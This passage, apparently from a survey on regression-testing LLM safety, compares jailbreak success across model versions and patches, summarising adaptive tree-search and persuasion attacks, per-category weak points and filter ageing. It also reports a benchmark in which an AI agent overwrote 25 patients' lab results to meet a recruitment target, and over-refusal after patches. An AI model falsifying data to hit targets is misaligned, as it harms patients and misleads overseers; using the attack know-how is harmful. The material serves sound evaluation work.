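When the developer replaces Larch Chat 1.0 with 1.1, every customer who takes the update gets a model with a different vulnerability profile, whereas the hospital's fine-tuning changes only one copy. An update may add a few safety examples, or it may combine a new base model, new post-training and new filters. Since outsiders can rarely tell which, most of the evidence comes from comparing two products with successive names, which measures the combined effect of everything the developer changed.

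### Early retests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same prompts to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Under one known jailbreak, GPT-4 answered 78 per cent of the time in the March version and 31 per cent in the June version, while GPT-3.5's rate only fell from 100 to 96 per cent.

More safety training probably explains part of GPT-4's fall, because the June version also answered fewer sensitive questions in plain wording. But that version was also worse at following simple instructions, such as a request for a particular answer format. A jailbreak that gives the model instructions works only if the model follows them, so some of the apparent gain in safety may have come from the model's weaker ability to follow instructions.

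A model's individual answers can also change much more than its overall score. On one counting task, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 30.6 to 48.2 per cent between the two versions, but 77.2 per cent of its answers were different. An update could likewise change much of a vulnerability profile while changing its average only a little.

*JailbreakRadar* (2024) reports a longer series of tests that repeated the same attacks every two weeks. The tests used the general names "GPT-3.5" and "GPT-4", which OpenAI could point to a new version at any time. From 16 February, success rates against GPT-3.5 declined for every attack except PAIR, while GPT-4's results were steadier. PAIR is an adaptive attack in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each refusal. This would explain the exception if the update mainly trained GPT-3.5 to recognise particular kinds of prompt.

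### Published attacks on newer models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 11 published attack methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models, using 60 harmful requests per method, ten for each of six kinds of harm. Its judge counts an attack as successful only if the model interprets the harmful request correctly and answers it completely. Success rates generally fell from older to newer models, most clearly within a family.

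The strict judge makes this more convincing than the earlier retests. To compare judging methods, Huang and colleagues had people label 330 responses that contained no stock phrase of refusal. The human labels imply 73 successes, but the method from *JailbreakRadar* counted about 305 because it tends to accept any response that sounds willing. GPT-3.5's decline in February 2024 may therefore partly reflect fewer willing openings rather than fewer useful answers. The judge model that Huang and colleagues used for their 12 targets agreed with the human labels 95 per cent of the time, but it may be less accurate on other models because all 330 responses came from GPT-4o mini.

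Under a strict judge, an attack succeeds only if the model both fails to refuse and gives a complete answer. Huang and colleagues found that attacks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models lost track of a complicated attack and wrote something useless. Newer models are usually better at giving complete answers, which by itself would raise success rates. The rates fell anyway, which suggests that refusals improved by more than enough to offset this.

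### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) found no such steady improvement across three recent Anthropic models (Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1). The study attacked them with 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It ran two kinds of attack in full against all three models, both with an open model as the attacker. In one-shot persuasion, the attacker rewrites the request once, for instance by appealing to authority, and gets no feedback. In tree search, which is adaptive, it tries several versions of the request, drops the weak ones and develops the rest over up to three rounds. A response counts as harmful if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, classify it as harmful.

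The table gives the results in per cent. The last three rows take account of attempts that got no text back at all.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| One-shot persuasion | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Both attacks pooled | 5.76 | 2.72 | 8.19 |
| Attempts that got a reply | 91.0 | 56.1 | 76.4 |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
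| One-shot persuasion, replies only | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Fable 5 was the most robust of the three versions, and Fable 5.1 was the least. Persuasion accounts for most of the decline between them. Its success rate rose from 0.42 per cent on Fable 5 to 7.63 per cent on Fable 5.1, almost as high as that of tree search, which takes far more effort. With 7,826 attempts per attack, the rise is too large to be sampling noise.

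Part of the ranking depends on how many of the five judges' votes Franco required. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold. Opus 4.8 had a slightly higher rate than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough (10.39 against 9.91 per cent with one), but a much lower one when all five judges had to agree (1.37 against 4.11 per cent).

Static attacks, including encodings and a role-play template, succeeded in 0.17 per cent of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 per cent on Fable 5. Franco did not run them on Fable 5.1, so it is unknown whether that model is as resistant to them as Fable 5.

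#### Fewer empty replies

A "reply" here means any text, including a written refusal. Franco treats an empty response as the model declining to engage, but a filter or a technical fault could also produce one. An empty response cannot be harmful, so a model that returns many of them looks safer.

A success rate is the share of attempts that get a reply multiplied by the share of replies that are harmful. Dividing the rates in the table shows that Fable 5 replied to about 61 per cent of persuasion attempts and Fable 5.1 to about 80 per cent, or 1.3 times as many. The eighteenfold rise in successful persuasion therefore came mostly from the share of replies that were harmful, which rose nearly fourteenfold. For tree search, the success rate rose by a factor of about 1.7, largely because Fable 5.1 replied 1.4 times as often, while the share of replies that were harmful rose by a factor of 1.2.

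However, each model replied to a different set of prompts, so the rates for replies alone don't cleanly measure the underlying models. If Fable 5's filters stopped the prompts that would have worked, the rate for its replies would make the underlying model look safer than it is. The overall rate matters more to a customer, because an attacker has to get past both the filters and the model.

#### Different weak points

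The three models were also weak in different categories. This table gives the success rates, in per cent, for both attacks combined in six of the ten categories. Some of the rates were calculated from Franco's published counts.

| Category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child safety | 10.8 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Criminal and economic harm | 8.2 | 1.7 | 13.5 |
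| Ethical and social harm | 5.5 | 4.4 | 12.6 |
| Harmful advice and manipulation | 3.8 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| Information and politics | 3.5 | 3.8 | 7.2 |

Franco also divided the categories into 55 narrower kinds of request. Opus 4.8 did worst on technical requests, where attacks succeeded 26.7 per cent of the time for phishing and ransomware and 21.9 per cent for exploit development. Fable 5.1 was weakest on psychological manipulation (45.6 per cent), white-collar crime (31.7) and violent content (27.6). Fable 5 had few weak spots, but it was the worst of the three on misinformation (21.7 per cent).

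Across all ten categories, the correlation is about 0.5 between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, 0.3 between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and zero between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1. Ten categories are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. Still, a tester who used Opus 4.8's results to predict Fable 5.1's weak points would have started with child safety and cybersecurity, two of the three categories in which Fable 5.1 did best.

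Whether an update looks like an improvement can depend on the attack used to test it. In the child safety category, the success rate of tree search nearly halved from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, from 10.2 to 5.5 per cent, and Franco takes this as evidence that targeted fixes can work. But the success rate of persuasion rose from 0.1 to 4.6 per cent. The pooled rate barely moved because the two changes almost cancel out.

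### A stronger attacker can look like a weaker model

The two Fable models are hard to compare because the attacker also changed. Franco used Qwen3-32B against Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and the newer Qwen3.8-27B against Fable 5.1, with refusals removed from both attackers. If the newer attacker writes better attacks, Fable 5.1 would look more vulnerable than Fable 5 even if the two were equally robust.

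In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models to measure how much the attacker affects the success rate. They removed the attackers' refusals first, then used four kinds of attack, including tree search and persuasion. An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam. The correlation was strongest for the exam's social-science questions, and the researchers suggest that good attackers may rely on psychological insight and persuasiveness.

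What counts is the gap between attacker and target. If *a* is the attacker's exam score and *t* the target's, both between 0 and 1, Panfilov and colleagues define the capability gap as

δ = log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) − log(*t*/(1 − *t*)).

For a typical target, the success rate *p* of the best attack then follows

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

An attacker that scores 50 per cent on the exam would succeed on about 4 per cent of requests against a target that scores 80 per cent. An attacker that scores 62 per cent would succeed on about 9 per cent against the same target. The measured vulnerability would roughly double even though the target had not changed.

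The stronger attacker could explain the whole rise under tree search, from 5.02 to 8.75 per cent, but it is much less likely to explain the rise under persuasion. If it had shifted the log-odds of both attacks by the same amount, persuasion would have risen from 0.42 to only about 0.8 per cent, far below the 7.63 per cent that Franco measured. Panfilov and colleagues also found that success rises more steeply with capability for stronger attacks. Tree search was the strongest overall of the four attacks they studied, so a better attacker should have helped it more than persuasion.

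That argument has a gap, because Panfilov and colleagues allowed up to 25 tries per request, whereas Franco's persuasion attack allowed only one. A poor attacker can make up for bad drafts with many tries, so skill, especially at persuasion, may matter more when there is only one. Fable 5.1 is probably more open to persuasion than Fable 5, but how much more is uncertain. Franco could settle this by attacking Fable 5 again with the newer attacker, but has not done so.

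The fall in child-safety failures under tree search is probably real, because the stronger attacker used on Fable 5.1 should not lower the success rate. However, a change in the first judge, which selects the responses that go on to the panel, could have contributed to the fall. Qwen3.7 Max was the first judge for the earlier models, but for Fable 5.1 the attacker judged its own results. The panel confirmed 93.8 per cent of the responses selected for Fable 5.1, compared with 59.9 per cent for Fable 5. The new first judge may have been stricter, in which case it could have missed more real successes on Fable 5.1.

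Experiments by Panfilov and colleagues also do not fully fit the steady improvement that Huang and colleagues reported for Llama. More capable targets were usually harder to break. The Llama 2 models and the 8B version of Llama 3 were much more robust than their exam scores predicted, but later Llama releases were not. Panfilov and colleagues note that Llama 2 was also known for refusing some harmless requests. When a developer corrects this overcaution, some attacks may work again.

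Attackers also improve while a deployed model stays the same. If someone releases a better open model to attack with, attacks on the hospital's unchanged model could succeed more often.

### From Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5

FAR.AI's test avoids the problem of a changing attacker because it uses the same fixed jailbreaks on every model. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. In biology, ten of the expert's jailbreaks reached the 75 per cent threshold for a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.3, and none did on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. Among the randomly assembled jailbreaks, more were universal in total on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

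The pattern would fit a fix aimed at biology, although Timm and colleagues don't know what the developer changed. The count of universal jailbreaks may exaggerate the improvement. If ten jailbreaks each worked on 78 per cent of biological requests before the update and on 70 per cent after it, the count would fall from ten to zero even though an attacker would hardly notice the difference.

The count of zero universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is even less certain because the judge missed a third of successful biological jailbreaks in a check against human labels. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would appear to work on only 67 per cent and would not count as universal. The error rate can't have been that high across all of Grok 4.3's responses, because the judge would then have been unlikely to find ten universal jailbreaks there. But if Grok 4.5 words its harmful answers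 differently, the judge may miss more of them. Average success rates for the same jailbreaks on both versions would be more informative than the number of universal jailbreaks.

The test cannot show changes between versions of the more robust companies' models. It found no universal jailbreaks in Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, and none in the later Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Franco's adaptive attacks did find a difference between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, so two models are not necessarily equally safe when a static test finds no universal jailbreaks in either.

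### The bias in replaying old attacks

The easiest way to test a new version is to replay the attacks that worked on the old one. This checks whether old failures persist, but it makes the new version look more secure than it is.

Suppose that, out of the same 1,000 attacks, 100 break Larch Chat 1.0 and 100 break Larch Chat 1.1, but only ten break both. The two versions are equally robust. If a tester collects the 100 attacks that broke 1.0 and replays them on 1.1, only ten will work, which looks like a 90 per cent reduction. The collection leaves out the other 90 attacks that break 1.1 because they didn't break 1.0. In the notation of a transfer matrix, where *S* and *T* are the sets of attacks that break the old and new versions, the tester has measured the transfer rate |*S* ∩ *T*|/|*S*| but not the size of *T*.

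Luck adds to the bias, since attacks that worked once by chance would often fail if retried, even on the old version. Replaying the collection on both versions at the same time removes this part of the bias, but it doesn't find attacks missing from the collection.

Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the 2026 prompt injection competition, and 45 per cent worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. But 344 of the attacks were in the set because they had already broken Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro wasn't in the competition, so no attacks were included for having broken it.

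Gemini 3 Pro still fails at most half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro when the 344 attacks chosen for their success on the older model are left out. About 1,206 of all the attacks worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all 344 were among them, 862 of the other 2,335 must have worked too, or 37 per cent. About 429 attacks worked on Gemini 3 Pro. Even if all of those came from the other 2,335, the rate there would be only 18 per cent.

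Gemini 3 Pro seems to resist these attacks better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the size of the improvement is uncertain. Because participants reused ideas across models, the remaining attacks may also suit Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro shares fewer of the weak points people found in 13 other models, but nobody in the competition had searched for weaknesses specific to it, so any new ones would not appear in its results.

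Settings can also make two versions look different. Kimi K2, another model that Dziemian and colleagues added after the competition, failed on 35 per cent of the attacks with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. The version that reasons first failed on 30 per cent, even though the set included 211 attacks chosen because they had succeeded against it. That selection raises the reasoning version's failure rate, so the real difference is probably larger than five percentage points.

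A model can seem more resistant than it is when attackers update their prompts and testers do not. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) traces successive versions of one popular role-play jailbreak. The newest version worked in all 200 attempts. The older ones worked less often, which the paper attributes to OpenAI learning to block them. A tester who replayed only an old version would have concluded that ChatGPT had become resistant to this kind of attack.

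The same caution applies to some of the falling success rates above. The jailbreak that Chen and colleagues used was already known, so OpenAI could have trained against it before June 2023. The 11 attack methods that Huang and colleagues tested were all public, and developers of the newest models had the most time to prepare for them. Franco's results are less exposed to this bias because the attacker wrote new prompts for each model, and FAR.AI's are less exposed because the expert did not tailor the jailbreaks to any model. These are also the two comparisons in which a newer version did worse, which may not be a coincidence.

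### Misconduct without an attacker

Updates can also change how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 40 simulated jobs in which the honest result falls short of a target. In one, an agent must invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 meet the medical criteria. One model met the target by overwriting the laboratory results of 25 other patients. Each job comes in two versions, one that requires the agent to meet the target and one that only gives it an incentive to do so. Four models judge whether the agent broke the rules on purpose.

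Li and colleagues compared nine newer models with their predecessors. The share of runs with misconduct rose in four pairs and fell in five. Only two changes were clearly larger than sampling noise. The share rose from 40.0 per cent in Grok 4.1 to 62.8 per cent in Grok 4.20, and from 6.3 per cent in GPT-5.1 to 21.2 per cent in GPT-5.5. Each model did each version of a job once, so most of the figures are based on 80 runs or slightly fewer.

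FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks on this same model, GPT-5.5. Refusing harmful requests and staying honest under pressure are different abilities, and a developer can improve one while the other gets worse. These misconduct rates don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, but they show that a newer model is not necessarily safer in every respect.

The severity of misconduct could also change separately from its frequency. Between Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro, the misconduct rate fell from 55.6 to 43.8 per cent, which could still be noise. The average severity score clearly improved, falling from 2.35 to 1.82 on a scale from 0 to 5.

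As with jailbreaks, an average can hide large differences between situations. In two of the jobs, the model does almost identical work, checking whether experimental data pass a statistical threshold and writing a report. Across the models that Li and colleagues tested, misconduct occurred in 66.7 per cent of runs when the report was for a journal submission, but in only 4.5 per cent when it was for a grant renewal.

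Research on the security of code written by language models supports the same conclusion. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven families, most of them over three successive versions. In every family, the newest version wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first. Yet the newest models from Google and OpenAI made some memory and integer errors that their predecessors had avoided. Santos de Moura and colleagues advise model developers to compare each version with its predecessor one type of weakness at a time, since the average can improve even when the model gets worse on one type.

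## Safety patches and how to test them for regressions

A safety patch has a narrow aim, whereas a new version of a model can change many things at once. Suppose Larch Chat 1.1 explains how to write malware when the request comes in a certain role-play template. An ideal patch would make the model refuse that request in any wording without changing the rest of its vulnerability profile. A patch that is too narrow stops the reported prompt but not a paraphrase, while one that is too broad also makes the model refuse a student who asks how antivirus software works. Either kind can cause a regression elsewhere in the profile.

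### Four kinds of patch

The most thorough option is to train the model further on the prompts that succeeded, with refusals as the target answers. This changes the weights, which every response depends on, so it can alter any part of the vulnerability profile. Ideally, success rates fall for the reported attack and similar attacks and stay the same for other attacks.

A lighter patch leaves the model's weights unchanged and adds a written instruction or a *learned prefix* before the user's message. A learned prefix is a short series of number lists used in place of words and adjusted by training until the model behaves as intended. Removing the patch restores the old vulnerability profile exactly. But the model processes the patch before every request, so its effects can be as broad as those of further training.

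Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, took three open models that they had trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, and added a written instruction to respond safely. This lowered the success rate of plainly worded harmful requests from about 70 per cent to between 28 and 57 per cent, but jailbreaks still worked every time. In a model's profile, an instruction like this would improve the result for plainly worded requests but not the results for jailbreaks.

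*Activation steering* changes the model's internal representations while it runs. If *h* is the representation at some layer and *r* is a pattern associated with refusal, the patch replaces *h* with

*h* + α*r*,

where α sets the strength. Steering every prompt in this way makes the model refuse more of everything. More selective methods add the pattern only if the prompt's representation resembles those of known harmful prompts, or adjust the strength to the prompt. They should lower success rates for every harmful prompt that the model represents in a similar way, whatever its wording, without affecting harmless prompts.

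An external filter checks a model's input or output without changing the model. A better filter stops more harmful answers, but the model is still vulnerable, and someone can exploit that by using it without the filter or by disguising a request well enough to get past the filter.

### PatchBench

Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to test how precise a patch is. They gathered 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, discarded the unsuitable ones, and sent the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. WildGuard flagged 6,380 responses as giving harmful help. A judge then ranked each model's flagged responses by comparing random pairs and choosing the more harmful response in each. The researchers read the top 200 for each model and kept 50, for a total of 400 confirmed failures.

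The failures differ from model to model. Cyber requests make up 58 per cent of the failures for Llama 3.1 8B, and weapons requests make up 54 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. Of the 309 distinct prompts, 241 appear in only one model's worst 50 and 68 appear in two or more. However, some of the 241 may break several models, since a prompt could work on all eight and still rank among the worst 50 for only one. The 68 shared prompts are also far more than the about five that would recur if each model's 50 were drawn at random from the 15,314.

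To test a patch, Canesse and colleagues had a language model write 29 neighbours of each failure. Nineteen are harmful variants: paraphrases, translations, and versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five of them keep the structure of the original request but ask for something innocent, and five use its harmful words in an innocent question. The patch then gets two scores, which the researchers average over all the failures tested:

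- harmful-neighbour correction = refusals of the original prompt and its harmful variants ÷ 20
- harmless-neighbour preservation = harmless neighbours not refused ÷ 10

A patched model that refuses 16 of the 20 harmful prompts and 3 of the 10 harmless ones scores 80 per cent for correction and 70 per cent for preservation. A model that refuses everything scores 100 per cent for correction but 0 per cent for preservation.

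The researchers tested four steering methods on four models. They also tested each patched model's general knowledge with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with both scores in per cent and the change in exam accuracy in percentage points.

| Method | Correction | Preservation | Change in exam accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 31.2 | 97.1 | – |
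| AST (steers every prompt) | 88.4 | 47.8 | −6.20 |
| CAST (steers only prompts that resemble harmful ones) | 81.5 | 70.8 | −0.07 |
| AlphaSteer (learns to leave harmless prompts alone) | 87.7 | 73.8 | −2.50 |
| AdaSteer (adjusts the strength to each prompt) | 88.5 | 65.3 | −5.81 |

With CAST, the model refused 81.5 per cent of the harmful prompts and lost almost no general knowledge, but its refusal rate on similar but harmless prompts rose from 3 to 29 per cent. A tester who checked only harmful prompts and general knowledge would probably approve the patch.

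The correction is also smaller than 81.5 per cent suggests, because the unpatched model already refused 31.2 per cent of the variants. Every original prompt had worked, so small changes in wording were often enough to stop an attack without a patch. Testers therefore need to run the variants on the unpatched model too.

On Mistral 7B, by contrast, AdaSteer preserved 96.0 per cent of the harmless neighbours but lowered exam accuracy by almost 12 points. A general exam and a test of harmless neighbours measure different kinds of damage, so a patch can do well on one and badly on the other.

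A method's results on one model poorly predict its results on another. AST had the worst preservation on all four models, but when Canesse and colleagues tested it as a check on the much larger Llama 4 Scout, it preserved 94.5 per cent and corrected only 62.5 per cent. The causes of CAST's needless refusals also varied. They came more from the structure of the request on Llama 3.1 8B, and more from its harmful words on Gemma 3 4B.

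WildGuard also scored the responses, and it missed 11 of 78 refusals in a check against human labels, so the true loss of harmless answers may be somewhat larger. A bigger limitation is that the neighbours stay close to the original prompts. They don't include new personas, ciphers or adaptive attacks, and the researchers tuned the steering methods on prompts of the same kinds. A high correction score is good evidence that a patch covers rewordings, but not that it would stop a different attack style.

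### A patch that stopped every attack

Arif and colleagues report complete success with their learned prefix. They trained it to imitate the refusals of a safer model, then to prefer that model's answers to the original ones. For a model with seven billion parameters, the prefix is about 5 megabytes and the model is 13 gigabytes, so a developer could send the prefix to customers within hours of finding a problem.

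On all three models, the success rate of 320 plain harmful requests fell to zero. Three kinds of jailbreak, each tested on 100 requests, also stopped working: published templates, a simplified search for optimised strings, and the adaptive attack PAIR. All three jailbreaks had worked every time on the unpatched models.

The tests included unseen attacks, since the requests came from different collections than the training examples and PAIR generates new prompts for each target. The prefix must therefore protect against more than the particular wordings it was trained on. But PAIR was limited to five queries per request, far fewer than a determined attacker would use, and zero successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 per cent.

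The tests did not include harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones. A model that refused every message would also have an attack success rate of zero. For this patch, Arif and colleagues otherwise checked only whether the responses were fluent, and a stock refusal is fluent. Their fluency scores for the patched models and the safer models are identical to four decimal places in all three cases, which would be very unlikely if the text were sampled separately. They tested general knowledge only for a different patch, against toxic language, and the PatchBench results show that a knowledge exam can miss needless refusals. The prefix quite possibly blocks too much, since it comes before every message.

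The same study gives an example of a safety patch regressing. Without the patch, Llama 2 7B produced at least one toxic response in 25 tries for 100 per cent of test prompts. A prefix trained to reduce toxic language lowered that share to 43 per cent. When the researchers trained the prefix further to reduce gender bias, the share rose to 58 per cent, even though half of the training examples still concerned toxicity. After a longer sequence of training stages that ended with refusing harmful requests, it reached 85 per cent.

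By then the model responded safely to 94 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 10 per cent before any patch. A test of only the newest goal would have shown a large improvement. Freezing each prefix and adding another for the next goal did not solve the problem, as the toxic share was then 93 per cent. Averaging three separately trained prefixes undid nearly all the gains.

### Filters that age

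Retraining a large model can take months, so developers often respond to new jailbreaks by updating a filter. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, studied how quickly such a filter goes out of date. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 ordinary requests, all dated between February and December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2 per cent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 per cent nine months later, because the jailbreaks in circulation had changed. A product can therefore become more vulnerable without any update.

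Piet and colleagues then used the detector to label each week's prompts, added them to its training data as though every label were correct, and retrained it. At a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 ordinary requests, the retrained detector missed 0.3 per cent of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 4.2 per cent for the detector that was not retrained. Retraining on correct human labels gave the same result.

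Self-labelling works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones and the detector starts out accurate. When Piet and colleagues started the detector with one week of human-labelled data instead of a month and retrained it every two months, it did no better than one they never retrained. Even the version retrained weekly caught only 10 per cent of the successful attacks from one automated method and 14 per cent from another, both absent from its data.

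A slower check caught 51 and 79 per cent of those attacks. When a prompt draws a harmful response, the check separates the template from the request, inserts ten other harmful requests into the template, and raises an alarm if the new responses cover at least five kinds of harm. It can detect unfamiliar templates because it tests what a template does rather than how it is worded.

Real ageing may be faster than these figures suggest. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are repeated samples of 76 prompts from a sharing site, drawn according to popularity. The study also assumes attackers don't know about the detector, but a real attacker who keeps getting blocked has reason to look for a way around it.

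### The patches to Claude Fable 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both models down for all users, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and gotten the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

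The return of Fable 5 on 1 July is a documented case of patching and retesting. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The government's testing centre, CAISI, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, went back to a set of approved US organisations, but Anthropic describes no patch for it.

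The published results leave out much of what a regression test should show. The 99 per cent figure is for the specific technique in Amazon's report, and Anthropic doesn't say how many variants it tried. It acknowledges that the filter flags more harmless coding and debugging requests, but gives no rate. It also says CAISI found both the old and new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", but that description doesn't show how much the patch improved them. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in Fable 5 two weeks after its return, but had not tested the June version for comparison.

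When the filter blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so the patched product's vulnerability profile depends partly on that model. In Franco's tests, attacks on cybersecurity succeeded much more often against Opus 4.8 than against Fable 5, although a successful attacker would get help from a less capable model. A tester needs to record which model gave each answer.

In August, Anthropic loosened another of Fable 5's filters, which had been blocking almost all questions about biology. It rewrote the filter's rules, consulted experts and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85 per cent fewer biology requests now go to the weaker model. Loosening a filter can let harmful requests through, so the test has to concentrate on them. Anthropic verified that the new filter would still "generally trigger" on harmful content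 and professional research that could be misused, but did not publish how often it failed to do so.

### Designing a regression test

A regression test runs the same prompts on the old and new versions, with the same settings and judge. Together, the studies above suggest five sets of prompts.

| Prompts | Question |
|---|---|
| Old failures in their original wording | Do known attacks still work? |
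| Fresh variants of those failures | Does the patch cover more than the exact wording? |
| New adaptive attacks against each version | Can an attacker find another way in? |
| Harmless neighbours | Does the patch block too much? |
| A broad set of harmful prompts, chosen in advance | Has anything else got worse? |

The old failures should include everything the developer has patched, because the latest patch may have undone an earlier one. But passing on these prompts is weak evidence, because the developer may have patched only the exact wording, not the underlying mechanism, as Timm and colleagues expect with well-known jailbreaks. They didn't compare original and adapted prompts to test this, but it is a sensible assumption for a tester. Someone who has not worked on the patch should write the fresh variants, so that the developer cannot train on them.

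For the adaptive attacks, the tester should use the same attacker with the same number of tries on both versions, since a stronger attacker makes a model look weaker. The tester should also collect several responses to every prompt and run the old version twice to see how many results change by chance.

Suppose a tester runs a broad set of 1,000 harmful prompts once on each version, and 100 of them work on the old version. The patch blocks 25 of these, but 25 others that used to fail now work. The overall success rate is 10 per cent both times, although the outcome has changed for 50 prompts.

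The patch may have replaced one weakness with another, or it may have done nothing. If 100 of the prompts each worked half the time, then in two runs of an unchanged model, on average 25 would work only in the first run and 25 only in the second. If two runs of the old version also differ on about 50 prompts, noise is enough to explain the result.

*McNemar's test* shows whether a patch has changed the overall rate. It ignores the prompts whose outcome stayed the same and compares the number fixed, *b*, with the number newly broken, *c*. With the usual correction for small counts, the statistic is

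(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

If the patch fixes 12 prompts and breaks 30, the test statistic is (18 − 1)²/42, or about 6.88. A patch with no effect on the overall rate would produce a value at least this large about 0.9 per cent of the time (*p* ≈ 0.009). The patch has probably made the model worse on this set.

A test that treats the two overall rates as if they came from different prompts would miss this. If 100 of the 1,000 prompts worked before the patch, then 118 work after it, and such a test gives *p* ≈ 0.20. McNemar's test is more sensitive here because it compares each prompt's results before and after the patch.

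McNemar's test cannot detect a change when a patch fixes and breaks equal numbers of prompts. With 25 fixed and 25 newly broken, the statistic is only 0.02. The tester therefore has to apply the test to each attack style separately. If all 25 fixed prompts were role-play and all 25 newly broken ones were encoded, the statistic would be 23.04 for each style, far too large to be explained by chance.

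Testing many styles also produces more false alarms. With ten styles, a common precaution is to require *p* to be below 0.005 instead of 0.05, and the 0.009 above would not be low enough. Prompts with the same template also tend to succeed or fail together. If all 30 newly broken prompts used one template, the tester would have found one regression rather than 30, and the calculated *p* would be much too small. Counting templates instead of prompts avoids this, but leaves fewer cases to compare.

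McNemar's test also requires the tester to choose prompts without looking at the results. If the list contains only old failures, every prompt already succeeded as an attack before the patch, so none can count as a new failure. The same calculation works for harmless neighbours, where *b* is the number the model refused only before the patch and *c* is the number it refuses only afterwards.

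## Predicting and identifying a model from its profile

A full vulnerability profile takes thousands of responses, and every new model, version or patch needs its own. Testers could save much of that work if they could use results from models they had already tested to estimate how vulnerable a new model is, identify the model behind a product, or choose a defence for it.

These uses need different kinds of stability. Estimating a model's overall attack success rate only requires that models that behave alike fail about equally often. Identifying a model is more demanding, because its profile must stay closer to its own earlier profile, or its parent's, than to any other model's. Reusing one model's defence on another only requires that the defence work on both, even if their weak points differ.

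### Estimating a new model's attack success

Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, sent 2,622 prompts to 82 models from 24 providers. The prompts are the last messages of published multi-turn attacks, each sent on its own, and 254 of them are harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The method places the models on a map according to how similarly they respond:

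1. The tester sends every model the same *m* prompts, called probes.
2. An embedding model turns each response into a list of numbers, so that responses with similar content get similar lists.
3. The tester calculates the distance between every two models from these lists.
4. A standard technique, multidimensional scaling, gives each model a position in eight dimensions that reproduces those distances as closely as possible.
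5. The tester estimates the new model's attack success rate from the known rates of models near it.

If μ*ᵢⱼ* is model *i*'s average embedded response to probe *j*, the distance between models *i* and *k* is

*D* = √((1/*m*) Σ*ⱼ* ‖μ*ᵢⱼ* − μ*ₖⱼ*‖²).

For example, if two models' responses are 0.3 apart on one probe and 0.4 apart on another, *D* is √((0.09 + 0.16)/2), or about 0.35. The formula doesn't include whether an attack succeeded. Refusals affect the distances because they read differently from answers, but a model's general style probably affects them too.

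To test prediction, Helm and colleagues took the 79 models with complete responses, repeatedly treated 50 of these models as already tested, and tried to pick out the most vulnerable quarter of the other 29. They scored the result by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.25 for random guessing. With 50 probes, under 2 per cent of the full set, the score was 0.94.

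Most of that result comes from ordinary sampling rather than the map. The 0.94 is the score for a weighted average of the map's estimate and the model's plain success rate on the 50 probes, with 84 per cent of the weight on the plain rate. The map alone scored 0.87. Adding the map to the plain rate reduced the average error by only 0.3 percentage points with 50 probes, but by 5.2 points with five, because sampling noise makes the plain rate much less reliable with so few probes.

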